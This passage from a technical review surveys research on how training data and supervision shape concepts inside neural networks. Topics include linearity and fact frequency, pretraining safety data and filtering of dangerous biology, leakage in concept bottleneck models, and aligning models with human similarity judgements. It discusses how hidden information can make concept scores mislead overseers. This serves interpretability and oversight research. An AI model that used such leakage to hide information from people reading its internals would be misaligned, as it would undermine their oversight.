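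A model can also answer factual questions correctly without representing the facts linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. The names of a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. An overseer who judged the model by its answers would greatly overestimate how clearly it represents this concept.

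The connection between frequency and linearity could help outsiders investigate a model whose training data is secret. Merullo and colleagues used linearity scores from OLMo to predict how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data. About 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for predictions based on how accurately and confidently the model recalled the facts. But the method had only a slight advantage in predicting how often a subject and object appeared together.

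### What the two designs can establish

Li and colleagues can attribute the effect to the training data because they changed it, but they studied one concept in one small model. Merullo and colleagues covered many relations in models trained on realistic data, without changing how often anything appeared. Facts that appear often also tend to involve famous subjects and to appear in more varied sentences, so frequency, fame or variety could be what makes a relation linear.

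*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It repeated part of the comparison on OLMo 3 7B, a newer model, with 28 relations, and found a correlation of only about 0.46 between linearity and how often subjects and objects appeared together. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the newer study scored faithfulness instead of causality, ranked the relations, and counted co-occurrence by whole document. Linearity correlated more strongly, at about 0.74, with how readily the model's representation of a subject promotes the answer when the prompt says only that the subject "is known for" something.

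Frequency could still be part of the reason, since a model may readily associate France with Paris because they often appear together in its training data. In the same study, the linear formula gave the right capital for seven of nine countries in the standard dataset, but for only five of 13 countries that appear less often in text. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust the data so chosen concepts reach the thresholds, but they did not try this.

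Linearity may matter for fine-tuning as well as for probing and steering. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary new labels for groups they already knew. For example, they fine-tuned a model to associate Paris and other places in Europe with "crab", then tested whether it also associated Munich with "crab". They tested 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The better a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning, the better the new labels generalised, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's recall of the original facts predicted generalisation less well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74.

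This is relevant to the Atlantis cities in the earlier section on small networks, where some fine-tuning failed to add new cities to an existing map. It also suggests that safety training might generalise better if the model already has a linear concept of harm, because such training relies on a limited set of examples. But these are correlations between factual relations, and nobody varied linearity to see whether generalisation changed.

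### When filtering weakens a concept and when it doesn't

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a larger-scale replication of the 4chan result. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Some models trained only on safe text. Others also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful material that the researchers had rewritten to explain the danger. The researchers introduced this additional material at the start of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%. In one version of the experiment, they also marked harmful text with a special tag.

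Models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue harmful prompts when the researchers tested them straight after pretraining. Starting the additional material earlier made safe and harmful text easier for a linear probe to separate, especially with the tags. Both results fit the idea that a model needs training on text about harm to recognise it. But the models given the additional material were also trained on refusals, so their safer behaviour does not show that harmful content alone would have helped. With ordinary text generation, starting the additional material after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave the safest models, even though starting it at the beginning gave the clearest separation.

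Rathi and Radford (2026) found seemingly contrary evidence in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their main method deleted individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. The largest model became so poor at predicting medical text that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Yet a linear probe on a filtered model could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered one.

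The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. It refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Removing whole documents worked much worse, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford explain that their result need not conflict with the one on toxicity, because a model that has never trained on medical terms can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text often consists of ordinary words, so a model has to understand how they combine to recognise it. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious diseases, which supports this explanation. They seem to have had a concept closer to "unfamiliar material" than to "medicine", which is enough for refusing every medical question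 but not for refusing some and answering others.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in post-training experiments on a model with eight billion weights, removing individual tokens was less reliable than other methods against broad, diffuse traits. Toxicity is probably closer to such a trait than to a specialised vocabulary.

Filtering can be very effective at keeping a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked much of this knowledge after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Their more selective filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied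 in the prompt, so a developer would want them to recognise it.

A developer therefore has to decide whether the model should lack certain information or be able to recognise and avoid certain behaviour. Filtering suits instructions for making a pathogen, because a model is safer without that knowledge. It suits insults less well, because a model can produce them from ordinary words without having a clear concept of abuse. Even when filtering does no harm, it may not be worth the effort. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing discussion of AI added little benefit once the training data included positive documents about AI.

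### The cost of keeping unwanted text

The most direct drawback is that the model behaves worse without steering, as it did in the 4chan experiment. A company that runs the model on its own servers can steer every answer. But if it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without steering, in which case training on 4chan text has only made the model more toxic.

Large models may be able to train on a lot of poor text without losing ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on a random sample of web text with training on five filtered versions of it. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million weights did better with the unfiltered sample, but a much smaller model did not. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped some of the larger models. Quality filters still help when computation is limited.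 The filters selected for quality, and the study measured how well the models predicted other text, so the results don't show whether the models' own output became more toxic.

Rewriting harmful text is an alternative to keeping or deleting it. In experiments by Sam and colleagues, models trained on the rewritten material from the start averaged 37.2% on general tests, compared with 36.1% for those trained only on safe text. The developer has to pay for the rewriting, and another model has to identify the harmful passages correctly.

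Nobody knows how much toxic text a large model would need. In the 4chan experiment, 10% was roughly two billion tokens. If the number of examples matters more than their proportion, as the thresholds for factual relations suggest, the same amount might be enough in a training set of two trillion tokens, where it would make up only 0.1%. Ordinary filters might leave that much in. If the proportion matters more, a developer would have to add about 200 billion tokens of toxic text, and the effect on the unsteered model would be much harder to justify. Training models of several sizes with the same number of toxic examples, and then with the same proportion, would show which matters more.

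## Training with labelled concepts and the problem of leakage

Adding 4chan posts to the training data gave a language model more data from which to form a concept of toxicity, but the developer could not directly influence what that concept became. Concept supervision lets the developer do so through labels. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues tested on birds and knee x-rays, also makes the network compute its answer from the labelled concepts alone.

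### From picture to concepts to answer

The network has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into one score per labelled concept, and a head f turns those scores into an answer:

answer = f(g(x))

The head never receives the picture, so anything that affects the answer has to pass through the scores. To build such a model from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues gave one layer exactly one unit per concept and trained the whole network to reduce

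total error = task error + λ × concept error

The concept error measures how far the scores are from the labels, and λ sets how much weight that error gets in training. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network. The encoder and the head can also be trained separately, the encoder to predict the labels and the head to answer from the true labels. Either way, people label concepts only for the training data.

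Suppose the bird network has three concepts, and its head computes

waterbird score = 3 × webbed feet + 2 × white wings − 2 × thick beak − 2.5

and answers "waterbird" if the result is above zero. A gull stands in long grass, and the encoder gives it 0.2 for webbed feet, 0.9 for white wings and 0.1 for a thick beak. The result is −0.3, so the network answers "landbird". A person who knows that the bird has webbed feet changes 0.2 to 1, the result rises to 2.1, and the answer becomes "waterbird". Setting either of the other two scores to its true value would have raised the result by only 0.2, which is not enough to change the answer, so the person also learns that the misread feet were the main cause of the mistake.

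For the same gull, λ determines how much the misread feet add to the total error. If each error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the task error is 0.85 and the concept error is 1.82, of which the feet account for 1.61. With λ = 1, the feet make up most of the total error. With λ = 0.01, they directly add only 0.016, and the network can reduce the total error almost as well by raising any score that pushes the answer towards "waterbird", whether or not it is the right one to raise.

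Koh and colleagues simulated the person making corrections by copying true values from the dataset. One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten features such as bone spurs. Correcting two features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird photographs needed several corrections for a large gain. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

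The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy in these tasks. The x-ray networks did slightly better than an ordinary network. The jointly trained bird network misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% when the two parts learned separately. The lowest error, 16.2%, came from a network that used the attributes only as an auxiliary task, a design that does not let people correct its predictions through the attributes.

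Labels also reduced reliance on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck network misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute like white wings, so it appeared against many scenes in training and the network could not predict it from any one scene.

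In one x-ray network with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse.

### How extra information gets into a concept score

Two species of gull might match on every labelled attribute and differ only in leg colour, which nobody labelled. If the concept scores recorded only the labels, the head would have to guess between the two species. But a score can be any number between 0 and 1, so the encoder can score white wings 0.95 when the legs are pink and 0.75 when they are yellow. Both scores count as "white wings present", so the concept still looks perfectly accurate, but the head can use the exact score to identify the species.

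This is leakage, where the score for a labelled concept carries information that does not belong to that concept. Leakage can lower the total training error. Guessing between two species gives a task error of 0.69, which leakage can reduce to nearly zero, while scoring half the gulls at 0.75 instead of 0.95 raises the average concept error by only 0.12. With λ = 10, that gap would increase the total error, but a gap between 0.95 and 0.94 would still reduce it if the head is sensitive enough to use the difference.

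Suppose a person sees that the yellow-legged gull has white wings and raises its white-wings score from 0.75 to 1. The head uses a score of 1 as a signal for pink legs, so this accurate correction makes it predict the wrong species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a hypothetical example in which a network classifies photographs of celebrities as male or female from labelled attributes, one of which is "young". If a basketball team's name appears in a picture and tends to go with men, the network can encode the name in the score for "young" and use that score to answer "male". Someone reading the concept scores would see only a slightly odd estimate of age.

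Leakage can occur even when the labelled concepts fully determine the answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained networks on two concepts and asked whether at least one was present. With λ = 0.01, the network in effect started computing the answer in the concept layer. The score for the first concept alone predicted the answer very well, and its distribution looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

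### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't reveal any of this, as the gulls show. Parisini and colleagues instead use mutual information, written I(a, b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Their main score for a concept is

leakage = I(predicted score, answer) ÷ H(answer) − I(true label, answer) ÷ H(answer)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer to begin with, and negative results count as zero. For the two gulls, H is one bit. The true label "white wings" provides no information about which species it is, and the predicted score settles the matter, so leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much the predicted concepts reveal about each other beyond what the true labels do.

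The researchers tested both scores on three synthetic datasets, as well as on the bird photographs and a skin lesion dataset. In one comparison, two networks predicted both concepts and answers with nearly perfect accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one network remained essentially 100% accurate, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks. Across eight test conditions, the main score's correlation with the accuracy lost by using true values ranged from 0.49, on the skin lesions, to 0.84.

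Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a head too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine, because the encoder then has to perform some of the computation the head can't. As the narrowing gap between the gulls suggests, raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values gave the task too little weight in training.

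These leakage scores examine one concept or one pair at a time, so they could miss information spread over several. Suppose a model's predicted scores for wings and beak are both high or both low for one of two species, and one high and one low for the other. Neither score alone identifies the species or predicts the other score, but together they identify the species. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would in principle detect this. It compares a classifier trained to predict the answer from the true concept labels with one trained on those labels plus all the predicted scores, and counts any improvement as leakage. In synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimate fell as the real amount fell in nearly every setting. It was unstable with noisy data and with some classifiers, and was occasionally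 negative, although a real quantity of information cannot be.

Debole and colleagues took a third approach. They ranked the concepts from least to most relevant to the task and trained a classifier on the least relevant ones, first using the true labels and then the predicted scores. If the classifier does better with the predicted scores, they must contain information that the true labels lack. They repeated this comparison while adding concepts one by one, and averaged the advantage of the predicted scores on a scale from 0 to 100%. They tested one network with human labels and four with labels from AI models that process images and text.

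| Source of the concept labels | Synthetic shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 41% | 10% |
| LLaVA, asked about each concept | 14% | 99% | 2% |
| CLIP, in a design called LaBo | 81% | 42% | 1% |
| CLIP, in a design called LF-CBM | 64% | 53% | 1% |
| Grounding DINO | 6% | 92% | 2% |

All five networks scored 95 to 99 out of 100 on the celebrity task, so a developer looking only at the answers would not have noticed the leakage. Much leakage remained even with human labels, and the scores for "big lips" and "bald" contributed the most to it.

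A low leakage figure doesn't always mean that a network learned good concepts. The Grounding DINO network leaked little on the shapes, but its answers were close to random, so its concepts held little information that could leak. The CLIP networks leaked almost nothing on the birds, but their bird concepts were far less accurate than those learned from human labels. The AI labellers were small by current standards. Better ones should make the labels more accurate, but would not remove the leakage that occurs with human labels.

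The strictest remedy is to train the encoder and the head separately and round every concept score to 0 or 1. In the gull example, 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1, which removes the information about leg colour. Parisini and colleagues treat such networks as free of leakage by construction, and measured leakage scores close to zero for them. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that rounded concepts can still leak a little. Separate training may explain the disagreement, since a head can learn to exploit the encoder's mistakes only if it trains on the encoder's predictions rather than the true labels.

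### The case for allowing some leakage

Rounding also leaves the network unable to tell the gulls apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is normal, because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. A network without leakage can then be accurate only if the missing information is not needed. The problem would be severe for a language model such as Steerling-8B, since no list could cover everything that text is about.

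Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the network keeps all the information about the answer that the input contains but the labelled concepts lack. Localisation means that each labelled concept has its own part of the representation, which a person can change without changing the rest. In the gull example, leg colour would have a separate unit, and the score for white wings would contain information only about the wings.

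To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for the network's task error when every labelled concept is set to its true value. The head then has to work with correct concepts as well as predicted ones. One test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A network with 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a network designed not to leak. The two networks predicted concepts about equally accurately, and correcting the first network's concepts improved its answers.

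The two networks also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in each head. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two non-leaking networks with different random starts. Without the extra penalty, only two matched.

This is good evidence that people can correct a network despite leakage, but weaker evidence that they can understand its answers. Five large weights can agree while 500 small ones together have a large effect, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy had to come from something other than the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaking network with the same list of concepts can't explain more. That is fair, but every answer from the non-leaking network depends only on scores that a person can see.

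Sufficiency is a strange goal for a developer worried about shortcuts. If the background predicts the species in the training photographs, it carries information about the species that the labelled concepts lack, so a network has to keep it to meet the condition. The condition doesn't distinguish a feature of the animal, such as leg colour, from a feature of the background, such as a patch of water. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. They are a general problem, but finding them is one of the main reasons for wanting readable concepts.

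Good results from corrections can also be misleading. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept selects the matching list. Training includes random corrections, so the network can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever list a truthful correction would select. The answer then improves partly because of the information stored in that list rather than what the person said about the concept. They found this effect in two of five datasets, including the birds. Earlier work had shown that removing up to 90% of the concepts left such a network's accuracy on birds essentially unchanged.

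### When a correct correction makes things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty applies when every labelled concept is correct, but a person with 50 concepts to check will probably correct two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examines what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts.

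They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm. For any small shortfall in sufficiency and any amount of harm, there is a case where localisation holds exactly and correcting the concepts does at least that much harm on average. This can happen because the correction changes the concept scores but not the unlabelled units. Suppose the encoder tends to underrate white wings in shade, an unlabelled unit detects the shade, and the head has learned to compensate. When a person corrects the wing score, the head still compensates and so overshoots.

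The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also contradicts the earlier argument less than it seems to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that corrections depend on both how the network stores information and how the head responds.

Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, trained networks on each, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without extra penalties, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average task error by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, it lowered the error by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was above its starting level at some point. Correction did more harm when the list left out more of what the task needed.

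The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because an order counts as harmful if the error rises above its starting point at any stage, even by a tiny amount. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054. These figures are averages over many photographs, so they do not show how badly a correction can go for a single bird. A real person would not choose attributes at random, and might do better or worse.

Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem with another penalty. During training they pick a random set of corrected concepts, correct one more, and penalise the network if its task error rises. Using both penalties cut the average largest rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout, though the concept scores were slightly less accurate than without the extra penalties. Training can therefore remove most of the danger in partial corrections, at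 least on this dataset, but in half the orders there was still a stage at which truthful corrections had made the network slightly worse.

### Pinning one concept in place with few labels

Bottleneck models need a label for every concept in every training example, which seems impractical for internet text. A developer worried about only a few concepts might not need a complete list. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) label a tiny share of the examples and use them to tie a concept to a direction chosen in advance, while the model learns the rest of the representation without labels.

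They tested this on colours. A small network takes in the amounts of red, green and blue, compresses them into a representation of four or five numbers, and reconstructs the colour. The method scales each representation z to length 1, so every colour is a point on a sphere. An additional penalty pushes apart colours that point in almost the same direction. For examples labelled "red", training also adds

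anchor error = 1 − z · v

where v is the chosen direction, here the first of the four or five dimensions. The error is zero when red points exactly along v. Only about 83 of 96,064 examples carried the label, and the labels were deliberately noisy.

Because the developers already know which direction represents red, they can steer without searching for it. Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the part of the activity that lay in the red direction. This removes almost all of the activity for pure red, so the network should output something like middle grey, which would give an error of 0.25. The measured error was 0.28. Errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not measurably change, and the effect on colours close to red was proportional to the square of their similarity to it.

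Deleting red permanently was harder. When Fraser and Wielopolski set all the weights to and from the first dimension to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had used the same dimension for both. The anchor had fixed where red went but had not kept other colours out of that dimension. They then trained a five-dimensional network with penalties that pushed all colours away from the red dimension, while the labelled examples pulled red back in. Deleting the dimension now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan intact.

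These figures come from the best of 60 training runs, chosen partly for how selective the interventions were. On a scale where 1 means that the damage depended only on similarity to red, steering averaged 0.95 and varied little between runs, while deletion averaged 0.86 and varied considerably more. A developer could train several small networks and keep the best, but could not do the same with large language models.

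The method's developers expected to need a curriculum and introduced the colours gradually in early experiments, but training on the full range from the start gave better results and was simpler to set up. The final method still varies the strength of the penalties during training, and for the deletable network the researchers first cleared the red dimension and then pulled red into it. They tuned these schedules by hand while watching the representation develop, which is much easier with four dimensions than with several thousand.

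Colours are also an unusually easy test case, because people can agree on how similar orange is to red and a formula can supply the labels. Nobody has an equivalent formula for deception, and the same sentence can be deceptive in one context and honest in another. Fraser and Wielopolski propose trying the method on small language models next.

### What the labels guarantee

Parisini and colleagues recommend that, before training a bottleneck model, developers train several classifiers to answer from the true concept labels alone. If even the flexible classifiers do badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the developer has to find more concepts or accept either lower accuracy or leakage. If the classifiers do well, the developer can train the two parts of the model separately, round the concept scores, and be confident that the head uses only information a person can read.

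That confidence comes mostly from the separation and the rounding. The labels provide a score that matches people's judgements on examples like the ones they labelled. In the experiment with shuffled backgrounds, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck networks got about 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% on the ordinary photographs. Unfamiliar scenes may be harder, or the encoder may have learned to recognise some attributes partly from the background. Rounding would not correct that reliance on the background, because a network that detects webbed feet from the presence of water still outputs a 1.

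None of these experiments trained a network further on new data, so they don't show whether labelled concepts persist. There is reason to doubt that they do in bottleneck models, because fine-tuning the whole network on new examples without concept labels amounts to setting λ to zero, and leakage was worst at low values of λ.

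## Training on human judgements of similarity

People who label concepts have to decide in advance which concepts matter, but they can avoid that decision by judging similarity instead. For example, most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out. A developer can train a network to make the same choice without anyone labelling the fox and the cat as mammals.

Most vision models pick the cat, which Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture. They describe AligNet, a Google DeepMind method that reorganises a model's representations to match human judgements of similarity. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

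### How AligNet works

The human judgements come from THINGS, a collection of millions of odd-one-out choices. These choices cover only a few thousand images, and a large vision model trained directly on them soon overfits to those images and loses many of its earlier abilities.

DeepMind therefore first built a teacher by freezing a large vision model, SigLIP-SO400M, and training a small linear adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices. The researchers used the teacher to label millions of new triplets drawn from a million other images, then fine-tuned other models, the students, on those labels. The new images were varied enough that the researchers could adjust all of the students' weights without overfitting. But because the labels imitate human judgements, the students can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

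Suppose a student starts with the similarities in the table, where a higher number means that two images are closer together. A standard way to compare it with the teacher is to turn each similarity s into a probability that the pair is the closest of the three:

probability of a pair = eˢ ÷ (the sum of eˢ over all three pairs)

If the teacher's similarities for the same pairs are 1, 3 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

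| Pair | Student's similarity | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 2 | 0.665 | 0.114 | −0.551 |
| Fox and cat | 1 | 0.245 | 0.844 | +0.599 |
| Starfish and cat | 0 | 0.090 | 0.042 | −0.048 |

The student puts the fox and the starfish closest together, so its odd one out is the cat. Under the usual error measure for comparing probabilities, training changes each similarity in proportion to the difference in the last column. This moves the fox closer to the cat and farther from the starfish.

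The teacher's probabilities can also represent uncertainty. Given lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree about the odd one out. A teacher that assigned each pair a probability of about one third of being the most similar would train the student to spread its probabilities in the same way. Lampinen and Greff report that the students' uncertainty correlated strongly with how long people took to choose.

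### What changed in the vision models

Lampinen and Greff found the original mismatch in many kinds of vision model, from image classifiers to models trained without labels. After fine-tuning, the students agreed with people substantially more often, both when arranging many images by similarity and on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices the researchers collected from people. The students had therefore learned more than just to agree with the teacher. They also became much better at learning a category from a single image and at handling test images of a different kind from the training images. Lampinen and Greff describe these gains as large but give no percentages.

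Fine-tuning rearranged the images at several levels, although nobody had given the students a hierarchy of categories. Images of two dogs moved closer together, and images of an owl and a truck moved further apart. In a plot of one classifier's main directions of variation, animals, food and furniture were mixed together before fine-tuning and formed separate clusters afterwards.

Some of this may be a change of emphasis rather than new knowledge. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already shown that a linear transformation fitted to THINGS substantially raises a network's agreement with people, even on images left out of the fitting. AligNet's teacher uses the same kind of transformation, and it cannot make any concept newly readable by a linear probe. If the adapter turns the activity h into Wh + c, a probe v on the new activity computes

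v · (Wh + c) = (Wᵀv) · h + v · c

which is just another linear probe on the old activity. If a probe can read "mammal" from the teacher, some probe could have read it from the frozen model. The adapter makes the concept count for more when the model compares two images, much as training on several tasks made the map more prominent in Park's city networks.

That would help explain the improvement in learning from a single image. A classifier can find a faint direction for "mammal" with thousands of labelled examples, but with one example it depends much more on which images are close together overall. The students could change throughout, so they may also have learned something new.

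Training on human judgements may not be necessary for a network to match them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared networks with 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. A network trained to sort images into eight broad classes matched the judgements better than any of the pretrained models in the comparison, and coarse training also beat training on 1,000 classes. The eight classes came from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, so some human knowledge probably entered through the captions. Still, the result suggests that developers can bring a network closer to human judgements of similarity by making its task coarser. High agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned fine distinctions, however, since sorting images into eight classes doesn't require distinguishing two species of gull.

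Agreement with human judgements of similarity may also make a model easier to understand. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Klaus-Robert Müller, who worked on AligNet, calls the research an important step toward more interpretable AI. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives this some support. Across six vision models, those that agreed more with people's broad judgements of similarity were also easier for people to interpret. Interpretability was not linked to agreement about fine visual detail or to performance on standard tasks. But six models are very few for a correlation, and the comparison does not show that raising a model's agreement would make it more interpretable.

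### Rewarding any word that fits

Language models learn from a similarly narrow signal. If the training text says "this sticker can be placed here", ordinary training rewards "placed" and penalises "attached" as though it were nonsense. In 2026 several researchers tried rewarding a whole set of interchangeable words instead. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, use the error

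concept error = −log(the total probability of all the words in the set)

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 10% to "placed", 20% to "attached" and 10% to "put". The ordinary error is −log 0.1, or 2.30, and training on it raises the probability of "placed" and lowers the other two. The concept error is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and training on it raises all three. It raises "attached" twice as strongly as "placed", because "attached" already has twice the probability. The concept error depends only on the sum of the three probabilities, so a model could minimize it by always choosing "attached".

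Unlike AligNet, this method uses no human judgements in training. At each position, Zhang and colleagues take the model's 100 most likely words and either keep those whose internal representations are close to the original word's or prompt a chat version of the model to choose. People only spot-checked the resulting sets of words. After training, the researchers use human ratings to test whether the model's measure of similarity has moved closer to people's.

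In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) tried an earlier version of the idea, training a model with eight billion weights on synonyms and broader terms for nouns. They suggest that this brings models closer to human abstractions, but they measured text prediction and accuracy on standard tasks rather than agreement with people. Their synonym sets were also loose, and one example lists "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake".

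Zhang and colleagues trained nine models, with one to eight billion weights, on 8,000 short passages. They applied the new error to nouns, verbs and adjectives that the model stores as single tokens, which make up about 24% of the text. To test the models, they averaged the last layer's activity over each sentence and checked whether these averages were close together for sentences that people had rated as similar in meaning. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for four of the models.

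| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary training on the same text | Synonym sets | Random word sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.6 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 33.4 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 53.9 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 46.7 |

Synonym sets improved all nine models by 0.4 to 6.0 points over the unmodified versions. Most gains were small, but the poor results with random sets show that it matters which words are grouped together. Emphasising nouns, verbs and adjectives in ordinary training did not produce the same agreement either.

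The models became better at predicting the exact noun, verb or adjective in the text, even though their training had also rewarded the alternatives. Over all words, their perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between) was about the same as before training, but one to two points worse than after ordinary training on the same passages.

### One word per passage is enough

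Giving the concept error more weight relative to the ordinary error steadily increased agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues also tried applying the concept error to all the eligible words in a passage (about 47 on average), half of them, a quarter, or just one. One word worked about as well as all of them, and slightly better in some models. Using only a quarter of the passages also made little difference.

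Zhang and colleagues conclude that one concept per passage is enough to teach a model the general preference for meaning over wording. The method therefore needs little training data, but the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to choose which concepts a model forms. If the model were learning concepts one by one, training on more of them should help more. Performance stayed flat, which looks more like a general shift in how the last layer arranges sentences. A direct test would be to train one model only on words about emotion and another only on words about tools, then check whether each improved mainly on its own subject.

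The gains disappeared after further training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the versions on 50,000 sentence triplets, pulling each sentence towards one that follows from it and away from one that contradicts it. Qwen 3 1.7B then scored 79.6 with no earlier training on word sets, 79.8 with earlier training on synonym sets and 79.9 with earlier training on random sets. For each of the nine models, the versions ended up within 0.9 points of one another. Comparing whole sentences improved agreement with human judgements far more than the synonym training had.

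*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) makes the concepts easier to inspect. Zheng and Shani built a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, each a set of words, and used it for nine models. Concept 1450, for example, includes "safety", "protection" and "security". After "practice the following sun", one small model trained this way gave "protection" a probability of 42% and "safety" 26%, compared with 39% and 34% after ordinary training.

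The scores on the shared, numbered list of concepts are hard to interpret, which makes them difficult for an overseer to monitor. Before training, the model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each, yet concept 1450, which includes both words, scored only 5%. The method divides a word's probability equally among all its concepts, and "safety" belongs to nine concepts and "protection" to 22. The scores are also calculated from the words the model is about to produce, so they do not show what it represents internally while choosing them.

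### Similar in what respect?

Even if a model agreed perfectly with people about similarity, an overseer would still need labelled examples to find a concept's direction, because rotating the whole representation space does not change any odd-one-out choice. The same is true of the hidden variables in the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues.

Agreement with human judgements also would not show that the model bases its decisions on the concept. Lampinen and Greff report agreement and accuracy, as do Zhang and colleagues, but neither group reports whether editing a concept changes the model's answer.

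Human judgements of similarity depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites work from the 1970s and 1980s showing that people weigh features differently in different settings. A cat seems similar to a fox when the subject is animals, and to a goldfish when the subject is pets. A single fixed arrangement of concepts can only be a compromise between these judgements.

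This is a serious problem for concepts like deception. "I posted the cheque yesterday" has the same meaning whether it is true or a lie, so training a model to match people's ratings of meaning doesn't push it to separate the two cases. Triplets could include the missing context. Suppose people see an honest answer about medicine, a deceptive answer about medicine and an honest answer about tax, along with what the model knew each time. Many would probably pick the tax answer as the odd one out because of its subject. To get them to pick the deceptive one, the developer would have to name the concept after all, by asking them to judge by honesty.

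## A scaling study of concept-supervised language models

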